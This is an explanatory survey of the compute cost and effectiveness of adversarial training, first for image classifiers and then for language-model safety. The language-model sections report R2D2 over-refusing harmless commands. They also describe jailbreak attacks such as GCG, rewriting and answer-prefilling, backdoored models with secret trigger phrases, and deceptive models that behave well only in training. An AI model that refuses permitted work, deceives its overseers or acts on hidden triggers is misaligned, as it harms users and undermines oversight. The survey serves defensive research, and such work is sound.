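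Training a large network and compressing it afterwards does not avoid the bound. Stopping training early might, because the theorem applies only to networks that fit their training data below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke took Rice and colleagues' finding that early stopping improves robustness as support for this. The theorem probably also doesn't apply to networks trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, because they train on each image only once or twice and have little chance to fit its noise.

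*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) later dropped the isoperimetry assumption, but its bound loses the factor d. In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) kept the original rate under several weaker conditions, including examples that depend on one another. Increasing a model's size may also not be enough to make it robust. Peter cites a result that random-feature models, in which only the last layer is trained, can stay fragile at any size.

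### Tasks that are hard to learn robustly

The data bound holds even for a learner with unlimited computing time. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) considers learners with limited time. It first shows that data is rarely the worst obstacle. For a broad class of problems, if a robust classifier exists, a number of examples roughly proportional to d is enough to find one, though the search may take exponential time.

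They then constructed a task on which that exponential time seems unavoidable. A simple linear classifier solves the task if robustness isn't required, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to learn a robust classifier. But any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data needs exponentially many of them to become robust. Gradient descent learns this way, so adversarial training would fail on this task no matter how many attack steps it used.

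*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaced the restriction on algorithms with a standard assumption from cryptography. In its task, the first bit of every input reveals the class. The remaining bits are truly random for one class and come from a pseudorandom generator for the other. A learner can classify unaltered inputs by reading the first bit. If an attacker sets that bit to 0, the learner must tell pseudorandom bits from random ones, which, under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can do without a secret key. A robust classifier still exists, because the key makes it possible to tell them apart.

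Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, pointed out that the known way of using the key is efficient only if the attacker changes a small, fixed number of bits. They used error-correcting codes to build tasks that tolerate changes to a constant fraction of the bits. They also proved a converse, that any task with an efficient robust classifier but no efficient way to learn one can be turned into a one-way function, a basic cryptographic tool that is easy to compute and hard to invert.

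This made them hopeful about natural images, since it would be very surprising if classifying photographs of cats and dogs produced a cipher. The converse uses a strict definition of "hard to learn", in which one efficient attacker defeats every learner, so milder kinds of difficulty remain possible. All of these results distinguish only between polynomial and exponential time, so a training method that takes twice as long as ordinary training and one that takes eleven times as long count as equally efficient.

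### No lower bound on the attack

None of these theorems gives a lower bound on the number of attack steps. One of them suggests that the need for more data is separate from the need for an attack. In the Gaussian model, robust learning provably needs more examples as the dimension grows, but the learner that succeeds just averages those examples and runs no attack during training.

*Sharp Fresh-Gradient Complexity of Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) gives a minimum number of gradient computations for min-max problems, the type of problem that adversarial training tries to solve. The minimum grows with the square root of the condition number, roughly the ratio between the sharpest and the gentlest curvature. But the proof requires the function being maximized to curve downwards everywhere, and so to have a single peak. In a deep network, the loss around an image has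 many peaks. When Mądry and colleagues restarted their search for the worst perturbation from different points, it ended at perturbations that lay far apart.

A proof of a lower bound for real networks would also have to cover methods that need no separate attack step, such as free training, which uses the same gradients to update the weights and the adversarial perturbations. The known lower bounds apply to data, model size and total computing time, and those for real images are rough estimates. The other evidence on these requirements comes from experiments.

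### Synthetic pictures for CIFAR-10

Real unlabelled pictures that resemble CIFAR-10 are in limited supply, so researchers began to generate them. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and applying it repeatedly to pure noise produces a new picture. In 2021 Sven Gowal and co-workers used such pictures for adversarial training in *Improving Robustness Using Generated Data*. With a million generated pictures, their WideResNet-70-16 reached 63.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, according to Debenedetti and colleagues. With 100 million, Gowal and co-workers reached about 66.1%.

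In 2023, Zekai Wang, Tianyu Pang and co-workers raised the record to 70.69% in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, using a better generator and up to 50 million generated images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, still treat this recipe as the state of the art and arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting. The generator learns only from the CIFAR-10 training images, so the recipe uses no extra real data, but it needs many more updates, each of which still includes a ten-step attack.

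Training the generator and producing images with it also take computation. Debenedetti and colleagues left this out of their totals because many trained generators are freely available, one set of images can serve many training runs, and producing that set takes little computation compared with adversarial training. The omission is reasonable for CIFAR-10, but a developer working with unusual images might have to train a generator first.

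Huang and colleagues also used the diffusion model during adversarial training, to push the classifier's internal representation of each attacked picture towards the diffusion model's representation of the original with noise added. This improved clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including in runs that already used synthetic pictures. The diffusion model stays frozen during training and is not used afterwards, so the finished classifier is no slower.

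### What more computation bought in 320 runs

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, which took more than ten thousand GPU hours. They varied the size of the network, the loss, the activation function, the length of training, the number of attack steps from one to ten, and whether the data included a million synthetic pictures. Then they divided the range of training computation into 19 bins, took the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted a curve:

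accuracy = C × (computation)^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, so a network at 60% would rise to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 66% would take about 14,000 times the computation. This figure is very sensitive to rounding, since an exponent of 0.015 would reduce it to about 600. Electricity use, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to computation.

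Debenedetti and colleagues fitted their curve to 320 runs, few of which used much data. Training their largest network for 400 epochs with ten attack steps and the TRADES loss takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The best run by Bartoldson and colleagues took about 34 times as many. According to the curve, that increase would raise the best accuracy of the 320 runs from 60.1% to about 62%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7%, with hundreds of times as many synthetic images. Debenedetti and colleagues had noticed that accuracy rose faster with computation when the training set included synthetic data.

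They also trained a model to predict a network's robust accuracy from its settings. The model's predictions depended most on the use of synthetic data, the loss function and the number of parameters, and less on the number of attack steps.

Debenedetti and colleagues cast some doubt on the published records when they rebuilt the setup behind Gowal and colleagues' 63.58%, checked it carefully, and got 59.92%. They concluded that such methods may depend on small details of training. The 3.7-point gap is larger than the gain from a tenfold increase in computation on their own curve.

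### A formula for robust loss

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a budget between network size and data. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images each. The networks saw nearly every image only once. The images came from seven generator settings and varied in quality, which the team measured by FID, the distance between the statistics of generated and real images. A perfect match has an FID of 0, and the seven settings ranged from 35.5 to 1.65.

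For a network with N parameters, D training pictures and an FID of F, they fitted the loss on attacked test pictures as

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

B = 9.89 × (1 + F)^−0.28

E = 0.48 × (1 + F)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. Increasing either one cannot bring the loss below E, but better images can lower E itself. Over the relevant range, robust accuracy is approximately linear in the loss L and is given by 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

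Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16, had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million pictures, 300 million of them different. With an FID of 1.65, the formula gives:

| Part of the loss | Value |
|---|---|
| Network size | 0.059 |
| Number of pictures | 0.075 |
| Floor | 0.561 |
| Total | 0.695 |

That loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of 73.6%. The measured robust accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The gap should be slightly larger, because the formula predicts accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack, and because the actual run also used one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones.

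Most of the loss would remain however large the model and dataset became, and the rest falls slowly as they grow. Halving the part that depends on model size and the amount of data would take 18 times as many parameters and 20 times as many images, or about 370 times the computation, and would raise accuracy by five percentage points. With unlimited model size and unlimited data of the same quality, accuracy would level off at about 84%, or about 90% if the images were perfect.

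The study also found that the network behind the 2023 record was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same computation, a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59%, about a point higher than the record-setting network of 267 million. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%. Near the best size, halving the network adds only about 10% to the training computation needed for the same loss, so a developer who will run the classifier many times can choose the smaller network and train it for longer.

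Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. Their own best run used more than 10²¹ operations, roughly a billionth as many. By their formula, the best use of 10³⁰ operations would be to train a network with nearly 3 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion perfect pictures. Training without the attack, which makes each update take nine times as much computation, would still require about 10²⁹ operations.

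Estimates this far beyond the data are uncertain. The fit covers networks up to 316 million parameters, and no generator had an FID of 0. A second formula, which fitted the lowest-quality images better, gives a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48 for perfect data, which alone lowers the plateau from about 90% to 87%. The study also covers only one dataset and one family of networks, and a better design could change the constants, so the estimate is best read as applying to the methods of 2024.

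### Why 7,822 and 6 are not comparable

Bartoldson and colleagues calculated training computation as 7,822 × N × D operations, where N is the model size and D is the amount of training data. This is about 1,300 times the usual estimate for language models, 6 × N × D, but adversarial training accounts for only a factor of nine in that difference.

The remaining factor of about 145 comes from the type of network. A language model uses each parameter about once per token (a word or part of a word), with one multiplication and one addition. A convolutional network applies the same weights across the whole picture, and D counts pictures instead of tokens. WideResNet-28-10 has 36 million parameters and needs 10.5 billion operations for one forward pass, or about 290 per parameter. A ten-step TRADES update is equivalent to 27 forward passes, so training takes about 7,900 × N × D operations, compared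 with about 870 × N × D for ordinary training of the same network.

### Attacked pictures that people misread

A plateau below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or from the test itself. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network and showed the altered versions to three members of their team and to GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model. The three people classified about 64% of them correctly on average, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. The people did much better on the original versions.

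If people would also have classified the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%, very close to the plateau for perfect training data. The agreement may be partly luck, because the plateau differs by three points between formulas.

The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people judging it classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid because the attack had removed or replaced what the label described. One picture of a horse, for example, looked like a dog after the attack. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

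The study's sample of three colleagues is small, and the study does not measure how well people resist attacks, because AutoAttack targeted the network rather than the people. It does suggest that a radius of 8/255 is too large for some small pictures. If an attack turns a picture of a horse into one of a dog, a network should not learn to answer "horse", so better training could not close all of the remaining gap to 100%. Attacks during training can also change what pictures show, so networks may be using part of their computation to learn wrong labels.

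### Cheap pretraining at web scale

ImageNet researchers have mostly used larger networks and more pretraining. Huang and colleagues, for example, generated four million synthetic images but started from networks pretrained on large image collections without adversarial attacks. Reported compute totals for adversarial training rarely include this pretraining.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Zeyu Wang and co-workers also ran the attack during large-scale pretraining. To limit the computation, they split the run into a long first phase with low-resolution images and a weak attack, and a short second phase with full-resolution images and a stronger attack.

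For a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them together, halving the image's height and width leaves a quarter of the patches and takes about a quarter of the computation. Using one attack step instead of three cuts the number of passes from four to two, counting K + 1 passes for K attack steps. Each update in the long phase would then need about an eighth of the computation of an update in the short phase.

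Adversarial training of a larger network on about a billion web images raised the best robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 by 11.4 points, to about 71%. No CIFAR-10 study has shown a single gain that large from scale alone. The comparison does not separate the effect of the larger network from that of the extra data, and real web images add information that a generator trained on the original dataset cannot.

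### The best results in late 2026

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, networks trained with synthetic pictures have improved like this:

| Network | Synthetic pictures | Parameters | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and co-workers, 2021 | 100 million | 267 million | 66.1% |
| Zekai Wang and co-workers, 2023 | up to 50 million | 267 million | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million | 366 million | 73.7% |
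| MeanSparse, 2024 | 300 million | 366 million | 75.3% |

In July 2026, Bunzel listed the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, modified with MeanSparse, as the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, and it raised this network's robust accuracy by about 1.6 points without another full training run. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) ranks the unmodified network first, perhaps because it used an older copy of the leaderboard. In either case the record is about two years old, and the newest of the 98 networks in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 list dates from 2024.

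Extra data has also recovered much of the lost clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.7% accuracy on clean images, compared with 87.5% for all 98 networks.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports that a Swin-L transformer ranks first on RobustBench for ImageNet at 4/255. The best Swin-L score in the 2024 survey of adversarial training was 59.6%, while web-scale training reached 71%, so the leaderboard does not show the highest published result.

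The attack contributed little to the rise in scores on CIFAR-10. All three training runs in the table used ten attack steps, while the synthetic images became more realistic and, by 2024, there were three times as many as in 2021. Scores from these runs are not directly comparable with those of fast methods trained on 50,000 images, because most of the difference comes from the data. It is not known whether a single-step attack would do nearly as well with 300 million images. Testing this would take a lot of computation. On the lower count, a ten-step run of that size takes about four and a half times as much computation as a single-step run.

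## Adversarial training for the safety of language models, 2018 to 2026

Adversarial training of a language model requires attacks on text, which are harder to define and compute than attacks on images. Early text attacks therefore took far more computation than the seven or ten gradient steps of PGD training.

### Why the overhead matters for alignment

An AI system can do well on average and still fail disastrously on a rare input. In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano listed this among the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with machine learning might be impossible. One remedy he discussed was training an adversary to search for inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour, but he warned that the search could take a great deal of computation. If finding the Nth failure took 2ᴺ seconds, as he supposed for illustration, a year of searching would find only eight or nine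 more failures than a day would.

Random testing is an even weaker safeguard, as Evan Hubinger showed in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). Suppose a model behaves acceptably on m test inputs and then handles n inputs in use. If every failure rate was equally likely before testing, the probability that it fails at least once in use is n/(m + n + 1). Keeping that probability to 1% takes about 99 tests for every use, which is impractical for a widely used system. The calculation also assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution, and a deceptive model might look for differences between them.

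Hubinger started from Christiano's notion of acceptable behaviour, which allows a model to decline a task or make an honest mistake. Christiano's definition also includes the condition that requiring acceptable behaviour should not make a hard problem much harder. Hubinger's ideal was a way to turn any training procedure into one that guarantees acceptable behaviour and is "not much harder to run". Both treated low overhead as a requirement, but neither estimated it.

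An adversary that has to produce actual inputs can't trigger some failures. Hubinger's example is a model that misbehaves only when it is given the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody has factored. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but the adversary would have to find them. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only describes a situation, and an overseer judges how likely the model is to misbehave in it. Much of the work then shifts from constructing attacks to judging the model.

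The term "training competitiveness" comes from Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). A training procedure is competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing the whole lead, so the tolerable overhead depends on the size of that lead. Hubinger thought relaxed adversarial training might need much more oversight than occasional checks, but might also make those checks easier to pass, because the model trains directly on them.

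### Paying people to find failures

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, paid contractors to act as the adversary. Their task was to continue a story by one sentence without injuring any character. One language model proposed sentences, and a smaller model with 304 million parameters filtered out those it judged injurious. A failure was an injury that the filter let through. They attacked the filter in three rounds and retrained it after each:

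1. Contractors wrote stories to fool the filter, which gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, paraphrased the successful ones, which gave another 12,514.
3. Contractors edited stories with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which gave 4,904 more.

After all three rounds, contractors needed 26 minutes to find a new failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The filter was as reliable as before on ordinary stories, where it missed two or three of 2,447 injuries. Readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones.

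The attacks added almost nothing to the computation of a training run, because Ziegler and colleagues replaced ordinary examples with attacks and kept the total at 166,210 examples. They trained each version of the filter with 25 different settings and seeds, for 12 hours each on one V100 graphics card, or 300 card-hours per version. The attacks added more human work. At 13 minutes each, the 4,904 edited stories would have taken about 1,060 hours, though the true figure may be lower because contractors had an easier target to beat when collecting training data. Ziegler and colleagues could not report the cost in money because a third party paid the contractors.

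Doubling an attacker's working time is a modest gain for a method meant to rule out catastrophes. The researchers also found more blatant failures than the contractors had, so the contractors' times probably overstate how well the filter would resist a skilled attacker.

### Searching over text

An automated attack can adapt to a model as it trains, but searching over text is slow. A language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker cannot move a token slightly along a gradient. The greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) attack uses the gradient only to suggest replacement tokens, then runs the model on hundreds of candidate texts and keeps the best. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, put the time for one such attack on a 7-billion-parameter model at 20 minutes on an A100 graphics card.

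Their training method, R2D2, borrows from "free" training the idea of keeping attacks from one update to the next:

1. Keep a pool of 180 attack texts.
2. Before each update, draw eight of them and improve each with five search steps against the current model.
3. Train the model to refuse these texts and to give the harmful answer a lower probability, and train it on ordinary conversations at the same time.
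4. Every 50 updates, restart a fifth of the pool.

The 500 training updates took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Generating eight attacks from scratch for each update, or 4,000 in total, would have taken about 1,330 GPU-hours, so reusing old attacks made training at least ten times as fast.

Under attack by GCG, the model trained with R2D2 complied with 5.9% of harmful requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models of the time. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as those that use another language model to rewrite the request. The trained model scored 6.0 out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, and a comparable model scored 6.5.

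The R2D2 model lost more usefulness than MT-Bench measured. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) wrote 40 harmless requests in the commanding style of HarmBench's harmful ones, and R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked politely, so it had partly learned to refuse requests based on their style.

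### Attacking the embeddings

Before a language model processes a token, it looks up a list of numbers called the token's embedding. An embedding, unlike a token, can change by any small amount, so PGD works on embeddings much as it does on pixels. Xhonneux and colleagues used ten attack steps to perturb the embeddings so that a particular harmful answer became more likely, then trained the model to refuse despite the perturbation.

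The method has two versions, CAT and CAPO. CAT mixes in ordinary conversations to preserve usefulness, while CAPO uses none and limits how far the model drifts from its original answers. The first two rows below are the paper's figures. The third is calculated from the paper's pass counts and compares each update with the same update without the attack.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to build one attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
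| Seconds per update on one A100 | 1,568 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Multiplier per update | 144 | 2.1 | 6 |

CAT's multiplier is low because about seven in eight of its training examples are ordinary conversations with no attack. Its 780 updates take about 42 minutes on one A100. It may be this fast partly because it trains only a small set of added weights and stores the rest of the model at low precision.

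The paper's best-known figure is a 299-fold saving for CAPO over R2D2. It is based on 2,000 R2D2 updates, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500. At 1,568 seconds each, 2,000 updates would take 871 card-hours, far more than the 128 reported. With 500 updates, the saving falls to about 75-fold.

Robustness to embedding attacks carried over to text attacks, though unevenly. Xhonneux and colleagues tested on 40 harmful requests, so a single request is worth 2.5 points:

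| Model | GCG success | Success of rewriting by another model | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B, embedding attacks | 5% | 10% | 99% |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% |

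The paper's text gives 40% instead of 60% for the rewriting attack on the R2D2 model, but both figures are well above 10%. Embedding training also lowered general ability. Zephyr's score fell from 60.3% to 56.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and from 7.28 to 5.51 on MT-Bench. Training two of the models on the same kind of data without attacks left GCG's success rate within 2.5 points of its starting value, so the robustness came from including attacks in training.

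A single attack step may be enough here too. CAPO with one full-length step reduced GCG's success rate on the small Gemma model by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps. The MMLU score fell by 2.5 points instead of 1.4. By the same pass count, the multiplier drops from 6 to 1.5. Xhonneux and colleagues called this experiment preliminary, and it covered one model and one attack.

### Attacking the internal activations

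Latent adversarial training perturbs the model deeper inside. Write f for the model's early layers and g for the later ones. The objective then has the same form as for images, with the perturbation added to the activations f(x) instead of the input:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

Latent adversarial training is close to relaxed adversarial training. Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) started from the same worry, that a deceptive model might behave well only while it recognises that it is being trained. Perturbing the model's activations might put it in the state that a hidden trigger would cause, without anyone having to find the trigger. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) gives another reason for the method, that the middle layers represent abstract features and attacking them can expose failures missing from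 the training examples.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) found that latent adversarial training could improve robustness to hidden triggers and new kinds of attack in both image and language models. They also found that robustness methods sometimes made models more vulnerable to failures the training had not covered.

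Their attack simply increased the loss on good behaviour. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed the perturbation at a specific harmful answer and applied it at four layers spread through the network. They combined this with embedding attacks and compared the result with ordinary refusal training. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

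| | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative computation of the added training | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Success of rewriting by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success of supplying the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

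With about nine times the computation of refusal training, the method of Sheshadri and colleagues greatly reduced attack success and lowered the MMLU score by about 2.5 points. Counting passes through the model, they put R2D2 at 6,558 times refusal training, more than 700 times their own method. But R2D2 used only about 36 times as many graphics-card hours as their method. The pass count ignores parallel processing, and a graphics card can evaluate many of GCG's candidate texts at once. Card-hours are therefore a better guide to what a developer would pay.

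They also tested the method on hidden triggers, using five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appeared. Ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, mostly failed to remove this behaviour. Adding latent attacks removed it in all five models without using the phrase in training, and lowered MMLU scores by less than a point more than preference training alone. In one model, the average harmlessness score when the phrase appeared rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with preference training alone, and to 2.7 with latent attacks added. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to Hubinger's hard case, although the researchers knew roughly what the harmful answers would look like.

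### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since kept the embedding attack, which takes relatively little compute, and tried to protect against more kinds of attack. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 method called MixAT, which adds some text attacks to embedding training and takes about as long to run as CAT and CAPO. Adding text attacks might help against the rewriting attacks that CAT resisted poorly.

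The same paper reports a 2025 result by Fu and co-workers on attacks that add text to the end of a request. The length of added text that models could resist grew with the square of the length used in training. If the result holds broadly, developers can protect models against long attacks by training them on much shorter ones.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, based on how models learn from examples in their input, for why perturbing embeddings should protect against text attacks. It derives an extra training penalty from this explanation. The paper still describes the search for strong attack texts as the main obstacle to training on text directly, so the gap in compute that motivated embedding attacks in 2024 has not closed.

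### Where the multiplier applies

The multiplier applies only to the part of training that uses attacks. If that part makes up a share s of the original computation and attacks multiply its computation by M, the total grows by s × (M − 1). If s is 1% and M is 9, the total grows by 8%.

| Share of training with attacks | M = 2 | M = 9 | M = 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 14% |
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 143% |
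| 10% | 10% | 80% | 1,430% |
| 100% | 100% | 800% | 14,300% |

Adversarial training of language models has mostly been a short final stage added to a finished model, whereas the standard recipe for image classifiers runs the attack throughout training. The top rows of the table are therefore the relevant ones for language models. When adversarial training is a small share of all training, cutting the multiplier from 9 to 2 saves at most a few per cent of the total, which is too little to justify a less robust model.

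This calculation fails if robustness has to be built in during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The attack would then apply to nearly all the computation, so a ninefold multiplier would make the whole model about nine times as expensive, enough to eliminate most leads over a competitor.

Some evidence suggests that a final stage of training changes too little in a model. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous knowledge and then retrained them on two examples, up to 20 times. This restored 74.7% of the lost performance on average, and 59.9% when the training to forget had used latent attacks, so the knowledge was evidently still in the models. This matters most when outsiders can retrain the weights. A developer who keeps the weights private may only need to stop the model from using that knowledge.

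The 8% also leaves out any extra pretraining a model might need to recover a loss of 2.5 points on MMLU. It leaves out people's time too, which may become the limiting factor if they have to judge each failure, as in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment. The example assumes that the ninefold multiplier holds for large models, but Sheshadri and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

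### How far the comparison with images holds

The history of image classifiers is encouraging only to the extent that language models resemble them. The two are most alike in how an attacker can search. Gradients work directly on pixels but not on tokens, and attacking embeddings or latent activations instead makes gradients usable again. This change accounts for most of the drop from thousands of passes per attack to 20, and it makes it possible to try the shortcuts that worked for images, including single-step attacks.

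The set of bad inputs is much less well defined for language models than for image classifiers. For images, the perturbation radius defines the set, and most pictures inside it keep their correct label. A harmful request can take any wording, and someone has to judge whether the answer is harmful. Ziegler and colleagues allowed any text and failed to train a language model as the adversary, partly because no automatic method could determine when it had succeeded. A limit on embedding changes gives PGD a clear boundary, but many points inside it match no real text and many harmful requests lie outside it. Low loss within the boundary is therefore only indirect evidence of safety.

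Independent testing has improved but still falls short of AutoAttack. HarmBench fixed a common set of 510 harmful behaviours, kept most of them for final testing and compared 18 attacks on 33 models. Before that, researchers did not agree on how long an answer to generate, a choice that can change the success rate by up to 30%. But every attack failed on some model and every model was weak against some attack, so no small set of attacks is known to be strong enough. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) notes that HarmBench is closely tied to training methods such as R2D2, which helps researchers develop attacks and defences together but makes the test less independent.

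Testing can take more computation than training. At 20 minutes per attack, running GCG once on each of HarmBench's 400 text behaviours would take 133 card-hours, slightly more than R2D2's training and about 190 times as much as a CAT run. This is why Xhonneux and colleagues used only 40 requests. Automatic grading adds further error. Sheshadri and colleagues checked some answers by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the successes their grader counted were false positives.

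Whether adversarial training that uses little compute protects against stronger attacks depends on how the attacks are stronger. For images, a stronger attack usually takes more steps within the same radius, and single-step training that avoids collapse comes within a few points of PGD training at the usual radii. In language models, robustness has similarly transferred to attacks that search longer or add more text. Transfer to a different kind of attack is less reliable, since CAT did not change the rewriting attack's success rate on Phi-3-Mini and lowered it only slightly on Mistral. Size alone may not make language models more robust. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between robustness and size within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters, whereas larger image classifiers become more robust under adversarial training.

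### When the training attack is also the test

Catastrophic overfitting shows the risk of measuring safety with the attack used in training, because a collapsed classifier scores higher on that attack than it did before the collapse.

None of these language-model papers reports such a collapse, but R2D2 shows a milder version of the problem. The model was almost immune to GCG, the attack it had trained on, but a different attack often succeeded, and the model refused harmless commands. Training is especially likely to produce refusal as a shortcut, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score under any attack. A safety test therefore has to include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

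Xhonneux and colleagues checked for misleading gradients by removing the limit on the size of the embedding perturbation. The attack then broke every model they tested, as expected if the gradients are still useful for finding attacks. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between loss under embedding attacks and loss under GCG. The reported p-value implies that this correlation came from only about four models, so it only weakly supports testing with embedding attacks instead of text attacks.

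The only results reported for the one-step version of CAPO are against GCG. Because GCG differs from the training attack, these results are more reassuring than results against one-step embedding attacks would be. A multi-step embedding attack would be closer to the PGD test that exposes collapse in image classifiers, and it takes little computation. Developers using single-step training would need to run this test often, because an image classifier can lose most of its robustness within 100 batches.

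### The case for optimism and the case against

The strongest reason for optimism is that, within two years, the attack went from requiring about a thousand hours of paid human work to running in under an hour on one graphics card. Acceptable behaviour may also be an easier target than correct classification, because a language model can decline when in doubt, while an image classifier has to label every perturbed picture correctly. Ziegler and colleagues' filter wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, with almost no effect on the quality of the stories, because the generator could try again.

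By contrast, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that robustness will keep lagging behind capability. Many alignment plans use a helper model to grade or check the main one. Training the main model to score well with the helper is in effect a long attack on the helper, and the attack grows stronger as the main model improves. The essay's best evidence is FAR.AI's work on Go, in which an adversary trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, a superhuman Go program, won 97% of games against it. The essay gives only a 20% chance that robustness will be solved before AI transforms society, and it favors alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable helpers.

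That estimate is from March 2023, before embedding and latent training had reduced the compute needed to train chat models adversarially. But the essay's main concern is whether defences work at all, and attacks that need less compute address only part of it. Sheshadri and colleagues still found ways by hand to get harmful answers from their most robust Llama 3 model. They also cite work in which adversarial training strengthened a hidden trigger instead of removing it, so more training of the same kind would have made that model less safe.

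A low multiplier makes it practical to train against many kinds of attack. If one kind adds 8% to the total, five kinds trained separately would add about 40%, and a shared training stage could add less. However, these methods cannot ensure that the list of attacks is complete. Developers can keep adding attacks to a chatbot's training as people discover them, but the first discovery of the rare catastrophic failures that concerned Christiano and Hubinger might come too late.

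### Paying at deployment instead

Developers can also leave the main model as it is and check its inputs and outputs with separate classifiers. This adds computation to every use of the model rather than to its training. Ziegler and colleagues' filter rejected 50% to 60% of proposed sentences, so the generator had to write 2 to 2.5 sentences for each one it delivered. Newer systems need far less extra computation. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported 23.7%, and in January 2026 the company reported about 1% for a redesigned version. Mazeika and colleagues recommend combining filters with defences inside the model, because an attacker who controls the model's answers may be able to make it disguise them from the filter. Attackers will also try to fool the classifiers, so these may need adversarial training too, though on a much smaller network.
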